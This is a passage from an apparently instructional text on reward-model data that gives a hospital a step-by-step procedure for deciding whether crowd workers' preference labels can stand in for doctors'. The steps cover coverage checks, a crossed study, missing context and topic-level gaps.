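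Anchors based on facts, such as a pair in which one answer contains a tenfold overdose, are safer, but they only work for raters who can recognise the error. Nearly everyone would notice an answer to the wrong question, but that anchor would mostly test whether raters were paying attention and would show very little about how they use the middle of the scale.

### A decision procedure

The hospital should first decide whose judgment it wants and how much those people should know when they choose. It can then set aside a random sample of doctors' choices, keep it out of training, and work through the following steps.

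1. Check coverage. Sort the hospital's questions by topic and use the domain classifier to find topics that the source barely contains. The crowd workers' choice probabilities are undefined for inputs they never saw, so no weighting can fill these gaps. Include the missing topics in the crossed study as well as the familiar ones.

2. Run the crossed study. If the confidence intervals for the gaps lie within the limit the hospital set, and there is no sizeable excess disagreement, treat the change as a covariate shift and reweight the crowd workers' comparisons. A flexible reward model may not need the weights. If some topics were missing from the source, buy labels for them. Crowd workers can supply these labels cheaply, since the study has just shown that they choose as doctors do.

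3. If the groups differ, look for missing context. Read the pairs with the largest gaps, ask raters for their reasons, and list facts that one group may have and the other may lack. Then repeat those pairs with the likeliest fact added for a random half of the raters in each group. If the gap closes and the deployed chatbot's prompts can include the fact, add it to the input. Return to the coverage check afterwards, because the source may contain only one value of the new variable, as when every question about recording phone calls came from New York. If real prompts will never include the fact, the difference remains a concept shift for the reward model.

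4. If a gap remains, find out where it is. When it is confined to a few topics, collect doctors' labels for those topics and keep the crowd workers' labels for the rest. Confirm the choice of topics on fresh pairs before spending the budget. The topics with the largest gaps in a small study are partly the ones with the most bad luck, so their gaps will usually look smaller the second time.

5. If the gap runs through most topics, collect doctors' labels throughout. The crowd workers' comparisons might still help a reward model learn general qualities such as relevance. To find out, the hospital can train one model with them and one without, and keep whichever better predicts the doctors' choices that it set aside.
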